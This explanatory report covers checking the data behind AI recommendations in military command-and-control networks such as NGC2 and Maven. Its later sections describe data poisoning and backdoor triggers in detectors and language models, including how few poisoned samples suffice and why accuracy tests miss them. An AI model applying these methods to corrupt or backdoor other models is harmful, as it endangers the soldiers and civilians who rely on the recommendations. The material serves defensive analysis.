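# Verifying the data behind AI recommendations in battlefield networks

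## What changes when a battlefield network includes AI

Verifying the data behind an AI recommendation means checking whether its inputs are genuine, unaltered, current and true, and whether the model that processed them was fit for the job. Armies face this problem because they have begun to put machine-learning models inside their command-and-control systems, the software commanders use to see the situation, plan and give orders. Such a model may label a vehicle in a drone video as a tank, summarize an hour of intercepted radio traffic, or rank possible targets. Its output becomes a recommendation when a person or another system is meant to act on it. Military networks have long had good methods for checking who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. Those checks are still necessary, but a recommendation can be wrong even when every message behind it passes them.

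### What a tactical network carries

A tactical network consists of the radios, data links, computers and software that connect units, sensors and weapons in the field. It carries voice calls, text reports, the positions of friendly units, video, radar readings, orders and requests for artillery fire. The US Army began fielding its current network in 2004 and is now replacing it with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), as Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*.

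*Army Modernization* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, divides NGC2 into four layers. The transport layer moves data over high-frequency radios, radios that link aircraft with ground units, and jam-resistant satellite connections. The infrastructure layer supplies computing and storage, with or without cloud access. The data layer gives all applications a common source of data and hosts AI services. Soldiers work in the application layer, whose central feature is a common operating picture, a shared map of the battlefield. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with all four layers by the end of fiscal year 2032. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that software deliveries to I Corps, which commands troops in the Indo-Pacific, were under way in October 2026.

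Connections in the field are often weak, and an enemy will try to break them, so data may reach a commander late, out of order or not at all. At a large test in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup for tablets they were still learning to use, Axios reported in *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*.

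A request for fire shows the usual path of data from sensor to commander. Breaking Defense's *'That's a tank'* (2025) describes an NGC2 exercise in September 2025 in which an observer on a hill and a drone located the target, and software passed the data through the staff to a gun on the range. A real operation has more steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists them, based on exercises of the US 18th Airborne Corps: soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those they cannot lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign each to a firing unit and fire. Before AI, people moved the data through most of these steps by hand.

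### What armies verified before AI

Verification in a battlefield network traditionally meant checking who sent a message, whether it had been altered, whether the reader was allowed to see it, and whether its content was accurate. The first three checks rely mainly on cryptography, while human analysts did the fourth.

A digital signature assures the receiver that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since, according to *Digital Signatures*, a page by the US standards institute NIST. The sender's device holds a private key, a secret number, while anyone may know the matching public key. The device runs the message through a hash function, which condenses it into a short digest, and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The receiver recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. If someone has changed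 one figure of a grid reference, the new digest does not fit the signature and the check fails.

The scheme depends on the private key staying secret, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) states. An enemy who captures a working radio with its keys, or turns its user, can send false reports that carry valid signatures. Security engineers call the compromised device or person an insider. Some radio nets use one secret key shared by all members, so a successful check shows only that some holder of the key sent the message.

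Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and access rules determine which users may open which data. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, filters what each user sees by role and clearance, which Probasco credits with helping NATO members to join an exercise in 2023. Such controls need checking too. A 2025 Army memo found serious security gaps in an early NGC2 prototype. Even when these controls work perfectly, they restrict who can access a report but don't check whether it is true.

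Before battlefield networks included AI, analysts were responsible for judging whether information was true. The US Army field manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* has an appendix for a "source and information reliability matrix". In the usual form of such a matrix, the analyst gives the source a letter for its reliability and the information a number for its credibility. The two grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a rumour and an unreliable one can be right.

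### The AI components

The word "AI" covers systems with very different weaknesses. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one system often does not apply to another. Four kinds of system matter most for recommendations about targets.

An image detector takes a picture or a video frame and returns boxes, each with a label and usually a score. It learns what a tank looks like from examples that developers have labelled. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match theirs. For an NGC2 exercise in November 2025, the 4th Infantry Division spent a week training models on "hulks", the old vehicles that serve as targets on its firing range. A detection then generated a fire mission, the data package that specifies a gun's target. The division's commander told Breaking Defense that a human looks at the machine's high-confidence detections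 and does the targeting from there. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) reports that a drone at the same exercise streamed live video over the network for automatic object detection.

A tracker links detections over time into tracks. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's identity, position and motion. The tracker predicts where the object should be now, matches the next detection to that prediction, and updates the track. When two vehicles pass close to each other, a wrong match can give one vehicle the other's identity.

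Report summarisers use language models to condense text or speech. Primer markets one that filters noise out of intercepted Russian audio, translates the speech into English and reduces it to bullet points. Wood and colleagues point out that a poorly trained summariser could flag a harmless local expression as suspect. An officer who reads only the bullet points has no way to notice the error.

A target ranker ranks possible targets, or the aircraft and guns that could strike them. The best-known examples outside the United States are two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel. Lavender computes a risk score for each person in a database from phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of residence, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from reporters'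 interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human must approve every strike.

Maven combines all of these functions. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project, and its main contractor is the software company Palantir. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East used 179 data sources to supply its copy. Detectors draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone video, and users can confirm or reject the labels. When a user selects a target, the system compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. Language models answer questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Commanders can also have the system list targets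 by type and rank them by strategic importance, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October.

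### How verified messages can yield a wrong recommendation

Suppose that a command-and-control system advises a brigade to strike a suspected missile launcher beside a farm road. The case is an invention, though it resembles one that Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch in *AI Decision Support Systems*, in which a system fuses intercepted conversations, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list. The advice to the brigade rests on five inputs:

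- a drone image, a few minutes old, in which a detector has labelled a long vehicle as a missile launcher;
- a radio intercept, which a language model has translated and summarised as talk of preparing to fire;
- an archived satellite image that shows vehicle shelters at the same spot;
- an entry in the target database that lists the site as a hiding place of an enemy missile unit;
- the positions of friendly units, none of them close enough to be at risk.

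Every one of the five reached the system in a message with a valid signature. The recommendation, however, is a new object that no sensor sent. In notation,

r = f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅; θ), with θ = T(D).

Here x₁ to x₅ are the inputs, f is the computation that combines them, and θ is the set of parameters, or numbers set by training, for all the models involved. Those parameters depend on the training data D through the training procedure T. The result r can therefore be wrong because of problems with the inputs, the models or the training data, and the signature checks can catch only some of the problems with the inputs.

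An input can be authentic and still mislead the system. The signature on the drone image shows that the image came from that drone's equipment and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the objects in it are what they appear to be. If the enemy has parked a wooden decoy by the road, the system receives an authentic picture of a decoy. Likewise, the intercept may be a genuine recording of an enemy operator reading from a script.

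An Army article, Heininger's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (2025), warns that models are only as good as the data they take in, but a model can also fail on good data. Probasco reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Such a drop in performance does not require a forged or altered message. In the launcher case, the model could have mislabelled accurate footage of a timber lorry under a tarpaulin as a launcher.

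Faults can also enter through the training data, months before the first message of the day. A detector trained on rusting hulks on one range may or may not recognise a camouflaged vehicle in a wood, and only testing can settle it. An adversary may also have altered some of the training examples to cause particular errors in the finished model, which is called data poisoning. A signature on the model file shows that the brigade is running the file its developers approved, but that file already contains the faults. The code scans that every NGC2 application must pass are similarly limited because they check for unsafe software, and a detector with clean code can still confuse a launcher with a lorry.

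Combining the inputs can also introduce an error. The function f treats all five as evidence about one object, and the signatures don't verify that assumption. If the intercept concerns a launcher ten kilometres away, all five inputs could be true and still fail to support the advice.

If the advice needs all five inputs to be right, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, even without enemy interference. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real inputs are seldom independent and not all advice needs every input. The models may also add errors of their own. The calculation still shows why staff cannot assume that a recommendation is verified because all the messages behind it are.

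### Authentication, integrity, currency, truth and provenance

In everyday speech, "trustworthy" covers several properties, and a check for one can pass while a check for another fails.

- Authentication is checking that data came from the sender they name. It can succeed while truth fails: an enemy with a captured tablet reports that the farm is empty of civilians, and the report carries a scout's valid signature.
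- Integrity means that nobody has changed the data since someone made or last approved them. It can hold while currency fails. The archived satellite image may match the original bit for bit although a farmer has since turned the shelters into barns. (Outdated map data preceded the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, according to a preliminary military assessment that Klare cites.)
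- Currency means that the data still describe the world as it is now. It can hold while authentication fails, as when an anonymous caller reports that the launcher is driving off at this moment, and is right.
- Truth is agreement with the facts. It can hold while provenance fails: the database entry is correct, but nobody recorded which report it came from, so the staff cannot tell whether it adds anything to the intercept or merely repeats it.
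- Provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to them on the way. It can be complete while truth fails. The record behind the intercept may lead without a gap to a real enemy radio, on which the operator was lying.

Machines can verify some of these properties more fully than others. With secret keys, software can check authentication and integrity in a fraction of a second with near certainty. Currency is harder to check because a message may be sent long after the observation it reports. A headquarters that forwards a two-year-old image today may sign it today. An old position report will also pass its signature check indefinitely, unless the report includes a time and the receiver checks it. No computation on a single message can establish whether it is true. A person or another sensor has to compare the message with the world or with other evidence about it, and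 provenance matters largely because it can be used to decide which comparisons are worth making.

### The comparison with human analysts

These problems are arguably not new. Human analysts also drew wrong conclusions from authentic messages, and nobody could observe their reasoning directly. An analyst asked for reasons may give ones that occurred to them only afterwards. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as manual, with many chances for error at each handover. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded footage that no one ever watched. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, as recalling that people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing them. If he is right, software that gathers the data could leave more time for judgement.

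The objection succeeds against anyone who expects AI to be perfect when analysts never were. Opacity alone is a weak reason to treat AI and analysts differently. Differences in scale, speed and the way errors spread are stronger reasons.

The first change is scale. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a war, and it covers output but not error rates. The people in the larger cell also looked at the data as they handled them, which provided some verification that no one had listed as a task. A cell of 20 has to add that verification deliberately.

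Speed makes this problem worse. Army leaders hope that firing units will make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, compared with two hours for a staff of 2,000. In the war with Iran, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in Harper, or about one every four minutes, day and night. Many people worked on those strikes in parallel, and some targets had surely been on file for years, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a given target. Still, it supports the warning by Rosen and Anderson-Samways that people can hardly verify such recommendations independently under time pressure.

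The least familiar difference is how errors spread. Analysts at ten command posts might each have a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a certain decoy for a launcher. If they err independently, one post in ten will be wrong on average, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the posts instead use copies of one detector that mislabels this type of decoy, all ten will be wrong when shown much the same view, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An enemy who discovers the weakness can exploit it wherever the detector is used. Analysts are not fully independent either, since they share schools, manuals and assumptions, but they vary more than copies of one detector do.

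Dependence on one supplier widens the problem. Maven's language-model functions ran only on Anthropic's models until the Pentagon fell out with the company in 2026. A senior official later conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", according to CSIS. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because once developers correct it, every post that receives the update gets the correction, which is faster than retraining analysts. Until someone notices the fault, though, agreement among ten posts using the same detector is not independent confirmation.

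## Mapping the inputs and the points where they can be altered

Checking the data behind a recommendation starts with knowing which data went into it. An input map lists each input along with its owner, its path to the model, the people and programs that can change it, how long it stays useful, and what the system would recommend if it were false. Engineers can trace most of this before a unit deploys, though the staff usually know better how fast each kind of report goes out of date.

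### Building the map

The simplest method is to start from the recommendation and work backwards. In the launcher case the brigade sees five inputs, but the software uses many more. It can place the vehicle beside the farm road only because the drone also supplied its own position, its camera angle and the time. The language model that summarises the intercept follows a written instruction, and the ranker has a threshold below which it shows nothing. A change to any of these can change the advice. If the drone's position is wrong by 300 metres, the system may put a real launcher in the wrong field. The map should also include the models, their training data and any list of schools and hospitals that the software should consult. If such a list never arrives, nothing in the output will show that it is missing.

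An input's owner is whoever can tell whether it is right and correct it if it is wrong. A drone platoon, for example, owns its video. Old database entries often have no owner, in which case nobody updates them.

Next comes the path. The drone image travels from the camera to a ground station, across the network into a shared store, and from there to the detector. At each stop some people and programs have write access, meaning that they can add, change or delete data. The full set of possible writers is the union of the sets at every stop:

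W = W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ

Securing a drone does little to protect its images if they pass through a store that 500 accounts can edit. A signature made at the camera would expose such an edit, but cropping or compressing the image also invalidates that signature, so the program that makes the change has to sign the new version with its own key. The receiver then has to trust that program as well as the drone.

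Data on a moving object's position stays useful for roughly as long as the acceptable position error divided by the object's speed. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in 12 seconds. If the strike needs its position to within 100 metres, a single picture taken five minutes ago is far too old, since the launcher could be 2.5 kilometres away, so the drone has to keep watching it. Vehicle shelters do not move, but their use can change, so the age limit for the satellite image depends on how often someone looks at the site again.

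The last entry requires an experiment. The team replaces one input with a plausible false value, leaves the others alone, and runs the system again:

r′ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, x₅; θ)

If r′ is still advice to strike, that false value could not have changed the decision by itself. If the advice changes, the input needs a stronger check. The test can miss an attack that alters two inputs at once. Five inputs make only ten pairs, but fifty make 1,225, and a team can't try many false values for each, so it has to choose the combinations that one attacker could plausibly reach.

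### DARPA's eight attack points

A map of inputs also needs the places where an attacker could interfere with them. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, drew a useful diagram of these for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It comes from a briefing to companies about SABER, a programme to build a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The diagram follows data from the sensors through storage and model training to the software that runs the finished model in the field. Bastian numbers eight points of attack:

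1. **Environment.** The attacker changes the scene in front of the sensors while developers are collecting training data, and the model learns from misleading examples.
2. **Sensors.** Direct interference with a camera or radar makes its readings differ from what is actually there.
3. **Sensor-to-data feed.** The readings leave the sensor correct but reach storage damaged or changed.
4. **Database.** An intruder alters stored records, including ones that developers will use for training.
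5. **Model.** Someone changes the model itself, so that it errs even though its training data were sound.
6. **Live feed.** The model in the field receives late, missing or degraded inputs, and its output gets worse.
7. **Probing.** The attacker studies the model's responses to learn how it works or to reconstruct its training data. This changes nothing in the system but can help with the other attacks.
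8. **Triggers and patches.** A backdoor trigger is a pattern that sets off an error planted in the model beforehand, while an adversarial patch is a pattern that confuses a model nobody has tampered with.

Signatures and access rules can prevent much of the tampering with feeds, databases and model files, but they can't stop a wooden decoy or a misleading pattern on the roof of a lorry. A security team that maps only computers and accounts will therefore miss these physical deceptions. According to Bastian, most earlier academic work also ignored attacks that someone could physically carry out and the full chain from sensor to output.

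The diagram's eight points omit the rules that combine several reports into one piece of advice and the screen on which an officer reads it. For a recommendation like the brigade's, both should be added, because an error in either could mislead the officer even if every model worked properly.

### Ranking the points in the launcher case

The table applies the map to the five inputs. It also covers the detector because the detector's errors can reach every post that uses it. The owners, writers and age limits are assumptions for this invented case.

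| Input and owner | Who can write to it | Greatest useful age | If it is false | Main attack points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone image (drone platoon) | Drone, ground station, video software | Seconds, unless the drone keeps watching | Strike on a lorry or decoy | Sensors, live feed, patches |
| Intercept summary (signals unit) | Intercept station, language model, editors of its instruction | Minutes | False urgency, so the staff hurry | Live feed, model |
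| Satellite image (imagery archive) | Archive staff, processing software | Until the site changes | Barns count as missile shelters | Database |
| Target entry (intelligence section) | Every account with editing rights | Until its review date | An ordinary farm becomes a suspect site | Database |
| Friendly positions (each unit) | Every device that reports a position | About a minute for troops on foot | Strike on friendly troops, or no strike on a real launcher | Sensors, live feed |
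| Detector (developer) | Developers, anyone who can load model files | Until conditions differ from those tested | The same mistake at every post | Environment, model, triggers |

A team should test false values in both directions, as the example of friendly positions shows. If a unit near the farm is missing from the data, the system may advise a strike that kills friendly soldiers. If the enemy can add a friendly unit that does not exist, the system may not advise a strike on a real launcher.

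No unit can guard every point equally well, so the team has to rank them. One rough method scores each point from 1 to 3 for consequence (how bad the result could be), reach (how many recommendations it affects) and ease of access (how easily an enemy could get there), then multiplies the three scores. The time and cost of preparing an attack, both among SABER's planned measures, are sensible guides to ease of access.

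| Attack in the launcher case | Consequence | Reach | Ease | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry in a target database that all users can edit | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Altered detector file | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Decoy beside the road | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| False friendly position from a captured tablet | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The database entry scores 2 for consequence because it would not produce a strike without other evidence. It still ranks first because one edit can affect every recommendation that uses the database. If the unit limits editing to a few named analysts, the ease score falls from 3 to 1 and the product from 18 to 6. This is probably the improvement that takes the least effort in this example.

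These scores are only ranks, so a 3 is not three times as bad as a 1. The decoy and the captured tablet have the same product, although only the tablet is likely to get friendly soldiers killed. A team should consider the separate scores as well as the product, and require a check whenever the consequence score is 3, regardless of the product.

### The Army's 2025 memo on NGC2

The NGC2 prototype shows how hard it can be to find out who has access to what. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo about the prototype. Stone (2025) reported the memo's main findings for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. According to the memo, any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need. The system kept no log of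 users' actions, and Chiulli wrote that "we cannot see what users are doing". It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. The published passages discuss access and misuse in general. They don't specify how much of the data an ordinary user could change, which is the most important question for an input map.

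Anduril, the defence company leading the prototype, replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone that teams had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

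These replies are compatible with the memo, since an early prototype can have serious gaps that engineers then close quickly. Such a review is meant to find those gaps before soldiers depend on the system. Palantir's answer covers only its own product, whereas the flaw counts concerned other companies' applications. All three replies came from parties with an interest in the programme, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

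### NGC2 in 2026

The Army has since put more of the system on shared software. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, with Palantir as a partner. A third company, Raft, supplies registries of the available data and tools that convert data between formats, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that, under the plan, data, applications and AI models will all pass through Lattice, Anduril's software platform. In October Anduril won a five-year Army contract with a ceiling of $1.8 billion. The first $162.8 million will extend the data layer to I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

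A common layer makes the inputs easier to map because the Army can set permissions and keep logs in one place. But in the launcher case, all five inputs would pass through that layer, so anyone able to change data there could alter any of them.

The amount of outside code is also growing. By the July 2026 test in the Mojave Desert, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and in October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more, according to Ceder. Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, in addition to the initial code scans, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does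 not report what they found. The incident is good evidence that the Army can isolate a suspicious program quickly, but not that it stopped an attack. The monitoring tools might also miss a program that wrote plausible false coordinates at its normal rate.

Some of these controls conflict with convenience. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to change this so that soldiers log in once while other security controls run in the background. The change was surely necessary, but it makes those background controls more important if an enemy captures a tablet that is already logged in.

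The Army is also trying to open up its data. *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (Harper, 2026) describes a task force, the Army Data Operations Center, that helps units get data held behind another security boundary. "We're going to knock that boundary down," its director, Colonel Reginald Evans, said in November 2026. His deputy said that problems that once took about two months to solve now take days. Wider access need not conflict with Chiulli's concerns if the Army controls read and write access separately. For example, a brigade may need to see another unit's target entries but not edit them.

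In April 2026 the Army was almost ready to introduce a continuous authority to operate, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Under such an arrangement, ongoing security checks replace much of the periodic approval that software otherwise needs, so security patches reach soldiers sooner. But an update can also add an input or a writer, and with frequent updates an input map may be wrong within months, so the team has to revise it with each release.

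### Why logs and write access matter more with a model

Open access was a danger before armies used AI, mainly because a spy could read secrets. AI models also make unauthorised changes more dangerous. An officer who reads an altered report may notice that it puts a farm on the wrong side of the river. A ranking model turns the same report into part of a score, so staff might see a launcher's score rise from 0.6 to 0.8 with nothing on the screen to show that an edited record caused it.

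The altered record also affects every calculation that uses it until someone restores it. Suppose an intruder changes a database entry at 09:00 and changes it back at 09:20, while the system produces 1,000 recommendations an hour. With a log of edits, investigators know that only about 333 recommendations could be affected, and a log of which records each calculation used would narrow that further. Without logs, they have to go back to the last database copy they trust. If that copy is a day old, 24,000 recommendations are in doubt, and most of the decisions that followed can no longer be reversed.

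Restoring the record may not undo all the effects of the false entry. If developers copied it into a training set during those 20 minutes, it can affect the next version of the model, which is a form of data poisoning. The error can also spread when one application writes results based on the false entry to the shared layer and another application uses them as input. Those results have a new name and a new, valid signature.

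A log can record that an account changed an entry at 09:00, but not whether the new entry is correct, and an insider's edit may look like routine work. A vehicle with a weak connection may hold its logs locally for hours, and the enemy may destroy it before it sends them. A unit should therefore restrict write access first and use logs to investigate what gets past the restriction.

### Data corruption as a military strategy

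The NGC2 memo concerned weaknesses that an enemy might exploit. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue more broadly in *The Data Is the Target* that the rise of AI analysis "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy". They cite the American use of Maven against Iran, the adoption of AI decision-support systems by Russia, China and Israel, and Iran's reported use of commercial AI models to find and target US bases. They also see potentially profound implications for civilian uses of data.

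Falsifying data is attractive to an attacker because one false record in a shared database could mislead many headquarters for months, whereas jamming a radio disrupts one link only while the jammer is working. The attacker might not need to succeed every time. If commanders learn that someone has altered some of their data, they may stop trusting the rest and lose the speed they bought the system for.

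An attacker who corrupts data for an AI system needs feedback on whether it is working. A false target entry may have no effect if the other inputs contradict it, and the attacker usually can't see those inputs or the resulting advice, so attempting to corrupt the data is easier than controlling the effect. The Allies had some feedback when they deceived Germany before the Normandy landings in 1944. They used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents to make Germany expect the main attack at the Pas-de-Calais, and they could read some of Germany's encrypted messages, which helped them judge whether the deception was working.

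There is strong public evidence that militaries now depend on such data, but more limited evidence that an enemy could reach it. Chiulli's memo shows that one important system was badly exposed at an early stage, but the Army says it has fixed most of the faults, and no published account indicates that an enemy exploited them.

There is even less evidence of actual attacks. In March 2025 Bastian told companies that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI models in operational settings. He was making the case for a programme to fill that gap, and he also said that nobody was red-teaming these systems under operational conditions. The lack of demonstrations may therefore partly reflect a lack of testing. His statement is also 20 months older than Bresnick and Probasco's article, which is a long time in this field. More recent warnings add to the concern but don't describe an actual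 attack. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that forecast from a US special operations leader, made in August 2026. The leader has access to secret information, and outsiders can't tell how much of the forecast is based on incidents.

The absence of public cases is hard to interpret because an army that discovers false data in its targeting system has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the attacker. An army without logs might never discover the false data. Bresnick and Probasco's argument is a plausible account of where the incentives lead, but the public record does not yet contain a confirmed case of one military corrupting another's AI data and benefiting on the battlefield.

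Neglect is better documented than sabotage as a cause of bad data. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes much of the problem to military routines that depend on incomplete, outdated or inconsistently maintained data. The outdated map data before the Minab strike fit that description, and no public account of them depends on sabotage. An old entry can produce the same wrong recommendation as a forged one, and assigning each entry a named owner and a review date gives staff a chance of catching either.

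## Protecting training data and model updates

A false training example is harder to undo than a false entry in a target database. Once staff correct the entry, the next recommendation uses the corrected version. Deleting the example from the dataset doesn't change a finished model, because training has already used it to set the model's parameters. Developers have to catch the example before training, detect its effect afterwards, or go back to a model trained without it.

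### How poisoned examples change a model

If an attacker has added false examples to a detector's training set, training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the total error on the genuine and false examples together:

E(θ) = Σ L(g(x; θ), y) + Σ L(g(x′; θ), y′)

Here g is the detector and L measures its error on one example. The first sum covers the genuine images x with their labels y, and the second covers the attacker's images x′ with their labels y′. The training software cannot distinguish the two groups, so it fits the detector to both.

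The effect of false labels depends on how they are distributed. False labels scattered at random contradict the correct ones, and the detector gets somewhat worse at everything. False labels on one kind of object cause a targeted error. If every picture of one launcher type is labelled "lorry", the detector will report that launcher as a lorry but still recognise tanks. In a backdoor, the false labels appear only on examples that share an unusual feature, the trigger, and the model learns to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. The genuine examples lack the trigger and so don't contradict this rule, so training can fit both groups almost perfectly.

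IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a page by the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A backdoor could make the model classify anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice the errors.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

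The table uses invented figures to compare an unpoisoned detector with three poisoned ones. The unpoisoned detector labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, including 190 of the 200 that show one type of launcher. None of the test images contains the attacker's trigger.

| Detector | Score on the 10,000 images | Score on that launcher type | Score on other images, all with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
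| Sound | 95.0% | 95% | 95% |
| General loss of accuracy | 88.0% | 88% | 88% |
| Targeted error | 93.1% | 0% | 93% |
| Backdoor | 95.0% | 95% | 5% |

The overall score shows the general loss but barely changes with the targeted error. That error is obvious when each type of vehicle is scored separately. The backdoored detector scores the same as the sound one on everything in the test.

A few triggered images would not help testers much. If three of the 10,000 test images contained the trigger, the score could fall by at most 0.03 percentage points, while the random choice of images typically moves it by about 0.2 points. If the trigger occurs in one image in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no triggered images.

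### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe these attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls, which implied that very large datasets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

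The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, and the models still behaved normally without the trigger.

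Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and subtler ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in a raw model survives the training that turns that model into a usable assistant.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even make the poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 exchanges in which a user named Michael asks for a list of numbers. The lists came from a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German, but they contained no German words. The model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the trained model gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts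 mentioning Michael and to none of the other test prompts.

The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which is closer to a vehicle detector. The poison was 500 images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. After training, the classifier also misread 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, although none of those digits had been poisoned. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, that share rose to 60.5 per cent.

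The likely explanation is contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link the German to either, and it tends to link it to the task. Clean examples of the same task without German rule out that link, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model:

S = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

S is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1, and nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison closely. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, S is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matching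 clean examples. These are close to the measured 0 and 72 per cent, but the researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, not to predict its size.

Checking each delivery of data separately is therefore not enough for a military developer. A team could train a trial model on a contractor's images, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by merging them with its own good images. The team should also test a model trained on the merged set. The evidence comes from two small language models and the digit classifier, so nobody knows how large the effect would be in a military system.

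Both studies weaken the case for one piece of official advice. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. The guidance limits this to cases with few poisoned examples, and Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which clean data did weaken an attack. But a team that doesn't know what the poison is can't tell whether its case is one where clean data would help, so it should not count extra clean data as a defence.

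### What carries over to military image and signal models

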